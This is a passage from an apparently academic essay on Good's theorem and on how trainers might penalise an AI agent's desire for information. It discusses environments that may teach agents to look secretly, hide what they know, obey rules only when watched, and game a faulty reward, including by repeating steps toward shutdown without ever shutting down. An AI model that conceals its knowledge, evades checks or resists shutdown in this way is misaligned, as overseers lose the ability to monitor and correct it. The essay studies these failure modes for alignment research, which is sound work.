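This test is called d-separation. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is the best possible test based on the diagram alone, at least for a single decision. If every path is blocked, the observation has no value, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If a path is open, the observation is valuable for some probabilities and rewards but may not be for others. For example, the path from the 60 per cent file to the reward is open, but the file has no value when both right answers earn a reward of 10.

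A diagram can also show which of two facts is worth more to an agent. Poh and Horvitz (1996) prove in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* that if one fact bears on the reward only through another, and the agent's decision affects neither, then learning the second for certain is worth at least as much as learning the first. If a question is about what a treaty contains, for example, the original treaty is worth at least as much to the research agent as a newspaper report based on it.

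### What a trainer can change

A trainer who wants to expose a desire for files needs questions on which reading them lowers the reward. But as long as reading is free, Good's theorem holds whatever questions, right answers, file contents and rewards for each answer the trainer chooses, so none of these choices can make reading lower an ideal agent's expected reward.

The trainer can reduce the value of the files to zero by including the answer in the question or filling the folder with irrelevant text, either of which blocks every path from the files to the reward. They can also reward one answer so highly that the agent should give it whatever the files contain.

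To distinguish an unintended motivation from the intended one, an environment has to make the unintended one earn less, and information with zero value doesn't do that. When a question includes its own answer, an agent that reads the whole folder anyway earns exactly as much as one that leaves it closed.

Adding questions on which the files make no difference shrinks the average gain from reading the files, but never to zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the average gain was 0.448, and another 1,000 questions on which they made no difference would halve it to 0.224. An ideal agent's gain from free information is never negative on any task, so if the information helps on one task, no other task can cancel out the benefit.

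This supports Ngo's claim about information much more strongly than he did. If information is free and the agent is ideal, it is impossible, not just hard, to design an environment where more access lowers the best attainable reward. To create one, a trainer has to break an assumption of the proof, for example by deducting reward for each file the agent opens.

### The assumptions of the proof

Skyrms spells out several conditions that Good left implicit, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, and Ahmed and Salow add others. For an agent in training, the main assumptions are:

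1. **Looking is free.** It costs no reward, time or missed opportunities.
2. **Looking doesn't change the state.** Skyrms gives the example of a film comedian who has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
3. **Knowing the result doesn't change the rewards or the available actions.** This fails for someone who learns the ending of a crime novel before reading it.
4. **Nobody sets up the situation differently because the agent looks, or because they predict that it will.**
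5. **Exactly one of the possible results occurs, and the agent can tell which.** Ahmed and Salow argue that imprecise perception may violate this.
6. **The agent's choice of action isn't itself evidence about the state.** Without this assumption, some theories of rational choice recommend refusing free information.
7. **The agent updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action.** It must also know in advance that it will do both.
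8. **The agent's probabilities match the training environment.** Good didn't need this to prove that an agent should expect to gain, but it is necessary for a claim about the reward the agent actually earns.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that makes something more likely without making it certain, such as a glimpse of a page in bad light. Skyrms showed that the agent doesn't even have to be able to describe what it has learned, as long as it trusts its future beliefs. Trust here means that the agent's current probability for a claim, supposing it will later give that claim 70 per cent, is also 70 per cent.

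A trained network may not meet the conditions on beliefs and choices. Good's theorem compares the best policy that uses an observation with the best policy that doesn't, and training may find neither. Suppose a file is right 55 per cent of the time. The best policy ignores it and earns 6 on average, but an agent that believes every file it reads earns 5.5. Strauss and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, which hold for exact values. A network has to estimate these values, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overrated.

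Free information can therefore lower the reward of a real agent. But this kind of loss is a poor way to penalise a desire for information, because the agent can avoid it by learning to judge its files better. Once it learns to ignore the 55 per cent file, it earns 6 again and can still open every file in the folder.

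## When more information does lower reward

A trainer can make information lower an ideal agent's reward only by breaking one of the assumptions of Good's theorem. There are several ways to do this, and each can be used to design a training environment. Training discourages whatever the agent loses reward for, so the main question about each environment is exactly what it penalises.

The agent might lose reward for having information available when it chooses (access) or for the act of getting it (acquisition). The trainer could tell the two apart by pasting the contents of a file into the question, so that the agent has them without doing anything. If the loss disappears, the agent was losing reward for acquisition.

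### Charging for information

The simplest way to make more information lower reward is to deduct some reward whenever the agent opens a file. In the earlier example, where a right answer earned 10, opening a file that was right 80 per cent of the time raised the expected reward from 6 to 8. With a deduction of 0.5, an agent that opens the file still gains 1.5 on average. With a deduction of 3, it expects 5 if it opens the file and 6 if it doesn't. The file that was right only 60 per cent of the time didn't raise the expected reward at all, so any deduction for opening it leaves the agent worse off by the full amount.

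Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, prove the same thing for animals, with reproductive success in place of reward. If making an observation lowers reproductive success by c and can't improve what the animal does, its value is exactly −c. They say this can happen when only one action offers any hope of survival, as when a predator is about to strike; when there is only one thing to see, as when no predators are around; or when the animal has no way of responding to what it notices. They suggest that these losses could help explain why animals become less responsive to their surroundings when they sleep, though they didn't test this.

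A trainer can copy these situations by putting the answer in the question and subtracting a little reward for each file the agent reads in the folder. An agent motivated only to answer the question leaves the folder closed and earns more reward than one that reads the files anyway. Even a tiny penalty makes this a distinguishing environment. A large penalty on useful files is cruder, because it also discourages reading that would have improved the answer.

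Deadlines work like fees, except that the agent loses time instead of money. Thinking takes effort too, as Leonard Savage pointed out in a passage Wheeler quotes in *Less is More for Bayesians, Too*. Standard decision theory implies that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π should first compute the digit, even if the effort outweighs the prize. Savage suspected that nobody could add the effort of thinking to the theory without creating a paradox, but he couldn't prove it. An agent with a limited number of steps uses up some of them on every page it reads, whether or not the trainer intended a penalty.

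Charges like these are common in real tasks, so an environment that includes them needn't look contrived. But a fee per file applies only when the agent obtains the information itself. If the trainer pasted the contents of the 80 per cent file into the question, the agent would gain 2 with no fee.

### When other people react

Information can also lower an agent's reward because of how other people respond to it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit this discovery to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that such responses can leave people worse off. For example, homeowners who all face the same risk of fire can insure one another, but once everyone learns whose house will burn, nobody will insure its owner.

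In the game of chicken, rewards depend heavily on who knows what. The agent and its rival drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table lists the agent's reward first and its rival's second.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can see what the other will do, each swerving half the time is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Against a rival who does this, the agent is equally likely to earn 3 or 1 if it swerves, and 4 or 0 if it goes straight, so it averages 2 either way.

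Now suppose the agent sees the rival's move before choosing its own, and the rival knows this. The rival goes straight, because the agent will then swerve to get 1 instead of 0. The agent's reward falls from 2 to 1.

If the agent can see the rival's move secretly, the rival still swerves half the time. The agent goes straight whenever the rival swerves, earning 4, and swerves whenever the rival goes straight, earning 1, so its average reward is 2.5. The observation therefore raises the agent's reward by 0.5 if it is secret, and lowers it by 1 only if the rival knows about it.

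A rival who can't see whether the agent looks in a particular round may still know how often it does. The rival gains 3 by going straight in each round where the agent looks, and loses at most 1 in each round where it doesn't. So if the agent looks in more than a quarter of the rounds, the rival should always go straight. The agent then earns 1 in every round, whether or not it looks. A training process that compares rounds with one another would therefore not penalise looking, even though the habit of looking has halved the agent's reward. The rival can discourage looking only by seeing the agent look and responding in the same round.

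*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from economics in which two firms decide how much of the same product to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms decide at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's decision first, the leader can make 6 units. The follower's best reply is then to make 3, which earns it only 9. The follower would be better off if the leader believed it would ignore what it saw and make 4 units as before. But once the leader has made 6, making 4 would earn the follower 8 instead of 9, so the leader has no reason to believe this.

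Good's proof relies on an agent being able to ignore what it learns. The follower in this game can ignore it, but the leader has already acted on the assumption that it won't. The follower also did nothing to get the information, and pasting the leader's decision into its instructions would lower its reward just as much. The game is therefore an exception to Good's result for having access to information as well as for acquiring it, provided that the leader knows about the access.

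Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change gives a player more information and less reward, unless there are restrictions on which features of the game can change. They also warn that a game with several equilibria has no single value of information. Chicken, for example, has another equilibrium in which the agent always goes straight and the rival always swerves. Being known to look lowers the agent's reward by 3 compared with that equilibrium, but doesn't lower it compared with the one where the roles are reversed and the agent already gets 1.

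In these examples, the information is about another player's move. It can also be about the state of the world, such as the contents of a file. Wheeler describes a game of this kind by the economist Martin Osborne. An agent can take a safe action or bet on one of two equally likely states, while a partner decides whether to cooperate. If neither knows the state, the agent plays safe, the partner cooperates and each earns 2. An agent that knew the state would bet on it, leaving a cooperative partner with nothing. So if the partner knows that the agent has learned the state, it doesn't cooperate, and the agent earns at most 1.5. If the agent learned the state secretly, the partner would still cooperate and the agent would earn 3.

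Used-car dealers have the same problem in George Akerlof's account, which Wheeler also discusses. Buyers know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay the price of a good car. Dealers usually solve this by offering warranties, but knowing as little as their customers would also help.

A trainer could put an agent into many games of this kind, since bargaining and competition are common. But in both chicken and Osborne's game, the agent does best by looking without anyone noticing. Unless secret looking is impossible, an environment designed to discourage curiosity will reward concealment, which the agent might then learn.

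### Predictors

People who can predict that the agent will look can also respond before it does. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples to Good's theorem, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first check whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, or $2 in the white box if she expected it not to, and left the other box empty. The weather doesn't affect what is in the boxes. An agent that checks will realise that she probably foresaw this and take the black box for $1, while an agent that doesn't check will take the white box for $2.

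This may be easier to arrange for software than for people. A trainer could run a copy of the agent on the same question and, if the copy opens the folder, lower the reward available in the real attempt before it begins. This would in effect penalise opening the folder. The agent may learn to leave folders closed in general, or only where it sees signs of a predictor.

Schwarz has two other examples with predictors, but in these the agent doesn't lose reward for looking. In one, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence about the boxes. The agent is then offered a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability. Without the note, the agent can expect to get $1. If it follows the note, it gets $0.90 on average. Causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause, recommends following the note after reading it, and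 so recommends not reading it. But an agent could read the note, take the box it would have taken anyway, and still get $1. The value of information is the difference between the best attainable rewards with and without it, so the value of the note is zero.

The other example builds on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. The agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor takes this into account. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates about the world. It takes only the opaque box if it hasn't looked, but takes both once it has seen what is inside. It therefore expects to find the opaque box empty if it looks, so it refuses to look. An agent that could look and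 still leave the $1,000 behind would get the $1 million.

### Knowledge the agent can't set aside

Some information harms an agent just by being known, as when someone learns the ending of a crime novel before reading it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, argue that a spoiler isn't free information, because knowing the ending changes what reading the novel is worth. Schwarz thinks the case also exposes a gap in the proof. Someone who reads a plot summary learns who the villain is and also learns that they now know this, and the second fact is what spoils the novel.

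Some useful tasks have the same structure. A reviewer may judge a paper more fairly without knowing who wrote it, and a tester may find more faults in a product's instructions without having seen the design. If a trainer had an agent review papers and marked it down for favouring famous authors, an agent that looked up the names and let them affect its reviews would lose reward.

But a grader who scores the reviews can only respond to what the agent writes. If the agent looks up the names and writes the same review it would have written without them, it gets the same score. The environment therefore discourages the agent from showing in its review that it knows the names. The agent might learn to be impartial, which is what the trainer wants, or it might learn to disguise its bias, but either way it would have no reason to stop looking up names.

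### Agents that mishandle information

Good assumed that an agent has a precise probability for everything. Bradley and Steele give an example without this assumption. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. The agent can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong.

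Before the agent learns which urn the coin has picked, its probability for black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1 on average. If it learns that the marble will come from X, its probability for black could be anything from 0 to 1, because the marbles in X might be all white or all black. Learning that the marble will come from Y has the same effect, which philosophers call dilation. The expected value of the bet could then be anything from −1 to 3. If the agent follows a cautious rule that judges each option by its worst expected value, it will turn the bet down and get 0. Knowing this in advance, it would accept a loss of up to 1 to avoid finding out which urn the coin picked.

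In a similar example from Wheeler, an agent has to bet 1 euro at even odds or pay 50 cents to get out of it. The agent wins if Germany wins the next World Cup and a fair coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. The agent puts Germany's chances anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, but its own probability of winning is exactly one half, so it considers the bet fair. Once it sees the coin land, whichever way it falls, its probability of winning could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, so under the cautious rule it pays the 50 cents.

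Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They prefer a more permissive rule for imprecise beliefs, which lets an agent choose any option unless another option is better under all the probabilities the agent takes seriously. They prove that this rule sometimes allows the agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

The cautious agent's loss also depends on when it decides how to act. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) considers an agent that applies the cautious rule to whole policies, each of which specifies what to do after every possible observation. For this agent, the value of perfect information is never negative. In the urn example, always betting on black is worth exactly 1 however the marbles are divided, so an agent that commits to this policy in advance can safely learn which urn the coin picked.

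Reinforcement learning is closer to choosing a whole policy than to deciding again after each observation. If an agent turned down the bet whenever it knew which urn was being used, it would average 0 over many rounds in which betting averaged 1. Training would push it towards betting, not away from learning about the urns.

Unusual attitudes to risk can also make an agent avoid free information. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox, in which a lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100. The table shows what four tickets pay, in millions of dollars.

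| Ticket | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D to C because D guarantees a million. Suppose they can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, as do C and D, so the information doesn't help. If it isn't, A and C are the same gamble, and so are B and D. Anyone who still prefers A to B must then also prefer C to D, so they will abandon one of their original choices. They therefore have a reason to stay ignorant in at least one of the two choices.

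Information that such an agent would rather avoid may still raise its reward. On average, C pays $1.39 million and D pays $1 million. If the agent originally chose D and switched to C after learning that the number was 11 or less, it would earn more on average than before. A trainer who rewarded winnings would therefore encourage the agent to learn whether the number was 11 or less.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that an agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. For example, an agent that expects to believe whatever it reads should leave the 55 per cent file closed.

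Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that the theorem can also fail for probabilities that are not countably additive. For example, someone who thinks every whole number is equally likely gives each number a probability of zero, although together the probabilities should add up to 1. No trainer can draw questions from a distribution like that, so this exception has no corresponding training environment.

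### Misleading observations

Files that are usually wrong don't harm an ideal agent, but Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which an accurate observation misleads. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours an even number, although 53 is odd. Wherever the hand is, the evidence favours the wrong answer about whether its position is odd or even.

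Someone now offers the person a bet on odd and a bet on even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, the person gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. After looking, they think the losing bet has a two-thirds chance of winning and buy it.

The example works only if the person doesn't know which three positions the glance has left open. Otherwise, they could work out that the hand is at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept this, and claim only that Good's theorem depends on a debatable view of how perception works. They argue that people can act on evidence without knowing exactly what it is. But a trained network can do this too, which makes the clock a poor way to discourage looking. If the network lost 60 cents after every glance, training would tend to make it buy the other bet, and it would then win 40 cents every time.

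Field and Bonsall suggest another way free information could do harm. An animal may follow rules of thumb based on typical results, and information that is useful on average can still have a disappointing typical result. Suppose that answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A file has a 20 per cent chance of proving A right, and otherwise leaves A and B equally likely. Four times out of five, reading the file lowers the research agent's expected reward from 6 to 5. But the agent would have answered A anyway, so it will be right as often as before, and a grader who scores the answers would see no difference.

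### Forbidding and fining

A trainer can also put some files off limits and penalise the agent for opening them. Since the 80 per cent file is worth 2, the penalty has to exceed 2 for opening it to lower the agent's expected reward. If the trainer checks the logs only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 10. In both cases, the agent loses reward for being caught opening the file.

Rules against reading certain information are at least as natural as fees for reading it. Medical records, sealed court documents and exam answers are all off limits to people who might find them useful. A rule still applies when the information is valuable, whereas an agent should pay a fee whenever the file is worth more than the fee.

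The agent could respond by following the rule, by following it only when someone might check, or by getting the same fact elsewhere. If a permitted newspaper article reports what a forbidden file contains, an agent that reads the article gains 2 without being penalised. The penalty alone doesn't determine whether this is acceptable or exactly what the trainer wanted to prevent.

A trainer could also penalise the agent for using forbidden information in its answers. But the agent can avoid this penalty by ignoring the information, so having it doesn't lower the best attainable reward.

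### Does every exception hide a cost?

Wheeler argues that an orthodox defence of Good's theorem fails. According to this defence, every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning, and once it is identified, the agent only has to weigh it against the benefit. Wheeler offers dilation as a case where information hurts someone deciding alone, which even Osborne, who accepted that information can hurt a player in a game, thought was impossible.

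The defence is clearly right about fees, fines and deadlines, and Bradley and Steele treat spoilers in the same way. It can also describe games. In chicken, for example, it can count the rival's response as a loss of 1.5 from looking, which turns a gain of 0.5 into a net loss of 1. But this wrongly attributes the loss to looking itself, because an agent that looks secretly gains 0.5 from the same observation.

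It fits dilation badly. Nobody charges the agent for learning which urn the coin flip selected, and nobody responds to the agent's having learned it. The agent just makes a choice that it would earlier have considered worse. Counting this change of mind as a cost of learning would make the theorem true by definition, because nothing could then be an exception. Wheeler is therefore right that Good's theorem isn't a principle that every reasonable agent must accept.

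But he doesn't give trainers another way to make information lower reward. His agent refuses information because of how it evaluates its prospects, whereas a grader rewards results. So the orthodox defence fails as a claim about rationality, but it is a good guide to designing environments. If information lowers the best attainable reward, somebody must be charging for it or responding to it, or the situation itself must attach a disadvantage to it, such as lost time.

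### Access and acquisition

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin contains a certain metal and on tails if it doesn't, without finding out which is true. The extra freedom can't hurt, because the agent can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is.

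A trained policy that receives an extra observation can use it or ignore it, so the best attainable reward can fall only if the observation changes something else, such as how other people treat the agent.

The recipes compare as follows.

| Recipe | What the agent loses reward for | How natural it is | What the agent could learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deadline | Opening files that are worth less than they cost | Very, since most research takes time or money | To find cheaper ways of getting the same information |
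| Rival who reacts | Being known to look or to know | Common in bargaining and competition, rare elsewhere | To look secretly |
| Predictor who reacts to looking | Being predictably curious | Contrived, though copies of the agent make it possible | To hold back where there are signs of a predictor |
| Task that needs ignorance | Letting its knowledge show | Occasional, as in blind reviewing | To hide what it knows |
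| Unreliable or confusing files | Drawing the wrong conclusions | Common, but better judgement removes the loss | To judge files better and go on reading |
| Ban with a fine | Being caught opening certain files | Very, since many records are private | To obey only when someone may be checking |

The agent never loses reward in these environments merely for having information, as long as it handles the information well and nobody else knows or cares that it has it. So Ngo's claim that it is hard to make access to more information lower reward holds up well. The main exceptions, where access does lower reward, require another party who knows or predicts what the agent knows, and these environments may teach the agent to be secretive.

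The claim is much weaker for acquiring information. A trainer can subtract a little reward each time the agent opens a file, runs a search or asks a question, even when the agent already has its answer. Researchers have already tried penalising language-model agents for their searches. This matters for Ngo's argument, which is about motivations, because an agent that wants information for its own sake will usually have to do something to get it. That motivation is therefore easier to penalise than Ngo's example suggests.

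A fee can't make the information less useful. An agent trained to pay 0.5 for each file still does better when it knows what the files contain. If it later finds a way to read them without paying, it gains the full 2 from the 80 per cent file.

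## How a useful means could become something wanted for itself

Lowering the research agent's reward each time it opens a file can expose a desire for information, but this matters to Ngo's argument only if training produces such a desire. Premise 1 is that an agent rewarded for the results of reading will often come to want information even when it has no use for it. This goes further than the undisputed claim that training will teach the agent to read when reading helps it answer.

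### How reward strengthens what came before it

Credit assignment is the step in training that decides which of an agent's choices to strengthen after a reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the basic method, which strengthens each action in proportion to its return, meaning the total reward that follows it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Trainers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action gets the same return. If the research agent opens a useful file, opens a useless one and then gives the right answer, training reinforces all three actions.

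Over many episodes, these accidents average out. Suppose reading raises the agent's chance of a right answer from 30 to 80 per cent, and the agent currently reads half the time. Its average reward is 0.55. Episodes in which it reads earn 0.25 more than this on average, and the others earn 0.25 less, so a training process that compares each return with the average will make reading more frequent. If a file makes no difference to the answer, opening it earns the same on average as leaving it closed, so training makes the agent neither more nor less likely to open it.

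However, training adjusts the whole network, and several computations inside it may have favoured the same choice. In a toy model, suppose the agent opens a file with probability

σ(wu + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The agent's estimate of how useful the file will be is u, which runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight it gives to this estimate. Its standing inclination to open files, whatever they contain, is b. After a better than average reward for opening a file, training raises w in proportion to u, and raises b in proportion to 1. So when the agent opens a file it considers fully useful, both go up by the same amount.

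Suppose w and b start at 0, so the agent opens each file with probability one half. Half the files are useful, and the agent can tell which. Training on the useful files raises w and b together until, say, both reach 3. The agent then opens 99.8 per cent of the useful files, but also 95 per cent of the useless ones, which it was never rewarded for opening. Opening a useless file doesn't reduce reward, so nothing in training pushes b back down. A small penalty for opening useless files would lower b, and opening useful files would then depend more on w.

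A real network is far more complicated, and b is only a habit of opening files. The habit becomes a motivation when it steers the agent towards knowing more by any available route. This could happen in an agent that makes plans. *Reward Function Design* explains that agents with a learned estimate of value generally judge complicated plans by that estimate, not by the true reward. Training makes the estimate resemble the reward on familiar tasks, but the two can differ elsewhere. If thousands of tasks have taught the agent to give a high value to situations in which it knows more, it may favour a plan that leads to more knowledge even when it has no question to answer.

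Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorems about power, used the same mechanism in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) to criticise the common assumption that trained agents will automatically want reward. He argued that reward in training strengthens the computations that led to it, which doesn't necessarily make the agent want reward itself. This is a good objection to predicting an agent's goals by asking what would earn it the most reward, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which says that agents come to want things that lead to reward, such as information.

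Training can strengthen a computation only if that computation already affects what the agent does, so a correlation with reward isn't enough. If the research agent never acts on a general interest in files, training can't strengthen that interest, even if acting on it would have increased reward.

### Why a standing desire may be cheaper

To decide whether a file is worth reading, an agent has to guess what the file contains and how that might change its answer. An agent that simply wants to read can skip this step. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, an agent that always read gained 0.448 on average, while one that judged every folder perfectly would skip the 20 misleading ones and gain 0.450. The difference is only 0.002, so a training process that stops within 1 per cent of the best score would not reliably teach an agent to judge each folder.

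This depends on there being no penalty for reading. With a penalty of 0.2 for each folder read, the agent that always reads gains 0.248. The agent with perfect judgement incurs the penalty only on the 900 questions where reading helps, so it gains 0.27. The advantage of working out what to read has grown from 0.002 to 0.022.

A desire for a means may also be easier to learn because the agent gets more practice at satisfying it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitutes that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. The research agent can open dozens of files for each answer it gives. Ngo and colleagues add that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, for example "follow instructions" instead of "follow instructions in English". In the same way, "find things out" is simpler than "find things out if the question is still open and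 the answer might change".

### Agents that do better with goals of their own

Around 2010, the computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto, the psychologist Richard Lewis and their colleague Jonathan Sorg studied what reward to build into a learning agent. They supposed that a designer judges the agent by some measure of success, which they called fitness, but can have the agent learn from a different reward. The best reward function is

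r\* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens during the lifetime of an agent that learns from the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E averages over the environments it might live in. The designer could always use fitness itself as the reward, so r\* can never do worse than that. The experiments showed that it can do considerably better.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 at every step when it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed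 the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst.

The agents that ate the most were built to avoid thirst for its own sake, although their designers cared only about food. Fitness peaked when thirst reduced the agent's reward by 0.04. Some agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding spent so much time on it that they ate less.

In a second experiment, the best reward encouraged something more like curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put food in two closed boxes. The agent could eat only on the step after opening a box, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore played with the empty boxes and learned to reach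 and open them, so it was ready when the food appeared. Some reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but these agents didn't always stop to eat.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that these benefits come from the agents' limitations. An agent that could plan perfectly would drink exactly when drinking led to more food, so it would gain nothing from a separate dislike of thirst. A reward that arrives sooner helps an agent that is still learning which actions lead to food.

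The experiments support part of premise 1 by showing that selecting agents for their results can favour those that want a useful means for its own sake. But the researchers wrote the list of possible desires and tried them one by one, and they built each agent to pursue its reward function. Ordinary training adjusts a network's behaviour directly, and the resulting network may not contain anything like a reward function.

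The kind of desire that training produces also matters. Animals learn during their lives to value things that predict food or safety, but Singh and colleagues note that these learned attractions fade unless the predictions keep coming true. Curiosity, by contrast, persists even when exploring doesn't lead to food, which suggests that evolution built it in. Rats will cross electrified grids to explore new places, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. More training on tasks where information doesn't help may weaken a trained agent's desire for information if that desire is like a learned attraction, but the desire could last much longer if it is more like built-in curiosity.

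### The comparison with human evolution

Ngo and colleagues compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want things that used to go along with this, such as the approval of their peers. Many now seek approval from strangers on the other side of the world, or from generations not yet born. Similarly, knowledge helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, but people are now curious about things that help with neither, such as distant galaxies.

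Evolution works on genes, which can't record where the water is in a particular valley, so it has to build in desires that are useful in many places and leave the details to learning. The same was true of the agents on the grid. Their built-in reward reflected that thirst always stops an agent eating, and each agent learned where the food and water were. The comparison with training is limited because training can store such details directly in a network, so it has less need for built-in desires. The research agent is a partial exception, because it keeps facing questions whose answers aren't stored in its network.

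The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* attributes a huge amount of human motivation to cultural evolution instead of selection in the ancestral environment, and notes that people differ in how curious they are. A love of astronomy may therefore owe as much to schools and books as to natural selection. Human evolution shows that selecting for results can produce creatures that want the means for their own sake, but we can't infer from a single history how often this happens.

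### Keys and chests

The experiment with keys and chests was an early attempt to produce such a desire in a trained network. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained with half as many keys as chests, and the experimenters then tested it with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent still collected every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to gather as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this because that goal offered more frequent chances to make progress than the intended one.

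The result can be read in at least two other ways. The agent may have wanted only to open chests, but mistakenly believed that another key would always let it open another chest, as it had throughout training. This would be an instrumental desire combined with a false belief. Or it may have had no goal involving keys, only a habit of moving towards anything that looked like one. Its attempts to reach the displayed keys favour this second reading, since it already owned those keys and a desire to own keys would not explain moving towards them. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and claim only to have found a plausible one.

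The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but not that the agent wants the means for its own sake. The experiment also used only one game, whereas Premise 1 concerns means that help across many tasks. An agent trained on varied tasks might learn more about when keys are worth having.

### When the reward pays for the means

A trainer can also turn a means into an end by mistakenly paying for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses this mistake using an environment with three states:

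- In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- It then reaches an intermediate state, which costs it 1 per step. It can stay there or move on.
- If it moves on, it reaches the goal, earns M and returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1 in 30 chance per step of leaving the common state. If it always moves on, each trip averages 30 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The agent earns 19 every 32 steps, or about 0.59 per step. This is the best possible average, which in general equals ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

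Suppose the trainer uses a faulty reward function that gives 1 per step in the intermediate state instead of −1. An agent that always moves on now earns 21 every 32 steps, or about 0.66 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. Training on the faulty reward therefore teaches the agent to stay there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

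In this example, any reward above about 0.65 makes the agent stay. If the agent had a 1 in 5 chance of leaving the common state, the reward would have to exceed 3.3, because the agent could return to the goal much more often.

The mistake can easily arise when a trainer learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone watching two clips of a game may prefer the one where the player climbs a ladder, because they know the ladder leads to a key. A common method of learning from such choices assumes that they reflect only what happens in the clips, so it assigns reward to climbing the ladder itself. In effect, it treats a state's value, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on, as the state's reward. The intermediate state has almost as high a value as the goal, because the goal is only one step away. In the example with M = 20, a blend of 90 per cent true reward and 10 per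 cent value is enough to make the agent stay.

In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent that learned from human feedback made this mistake in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key it needed to finish the level. The same mistake could make an agent avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent can get more reward by repeating those steps without ever shutting down.

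Designers can sometimes avoid the problem when they write the reward themselves. In 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for moving closer to its destination, and learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to give bonuses for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Their method takes the bonus back when the agent loses the progress, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

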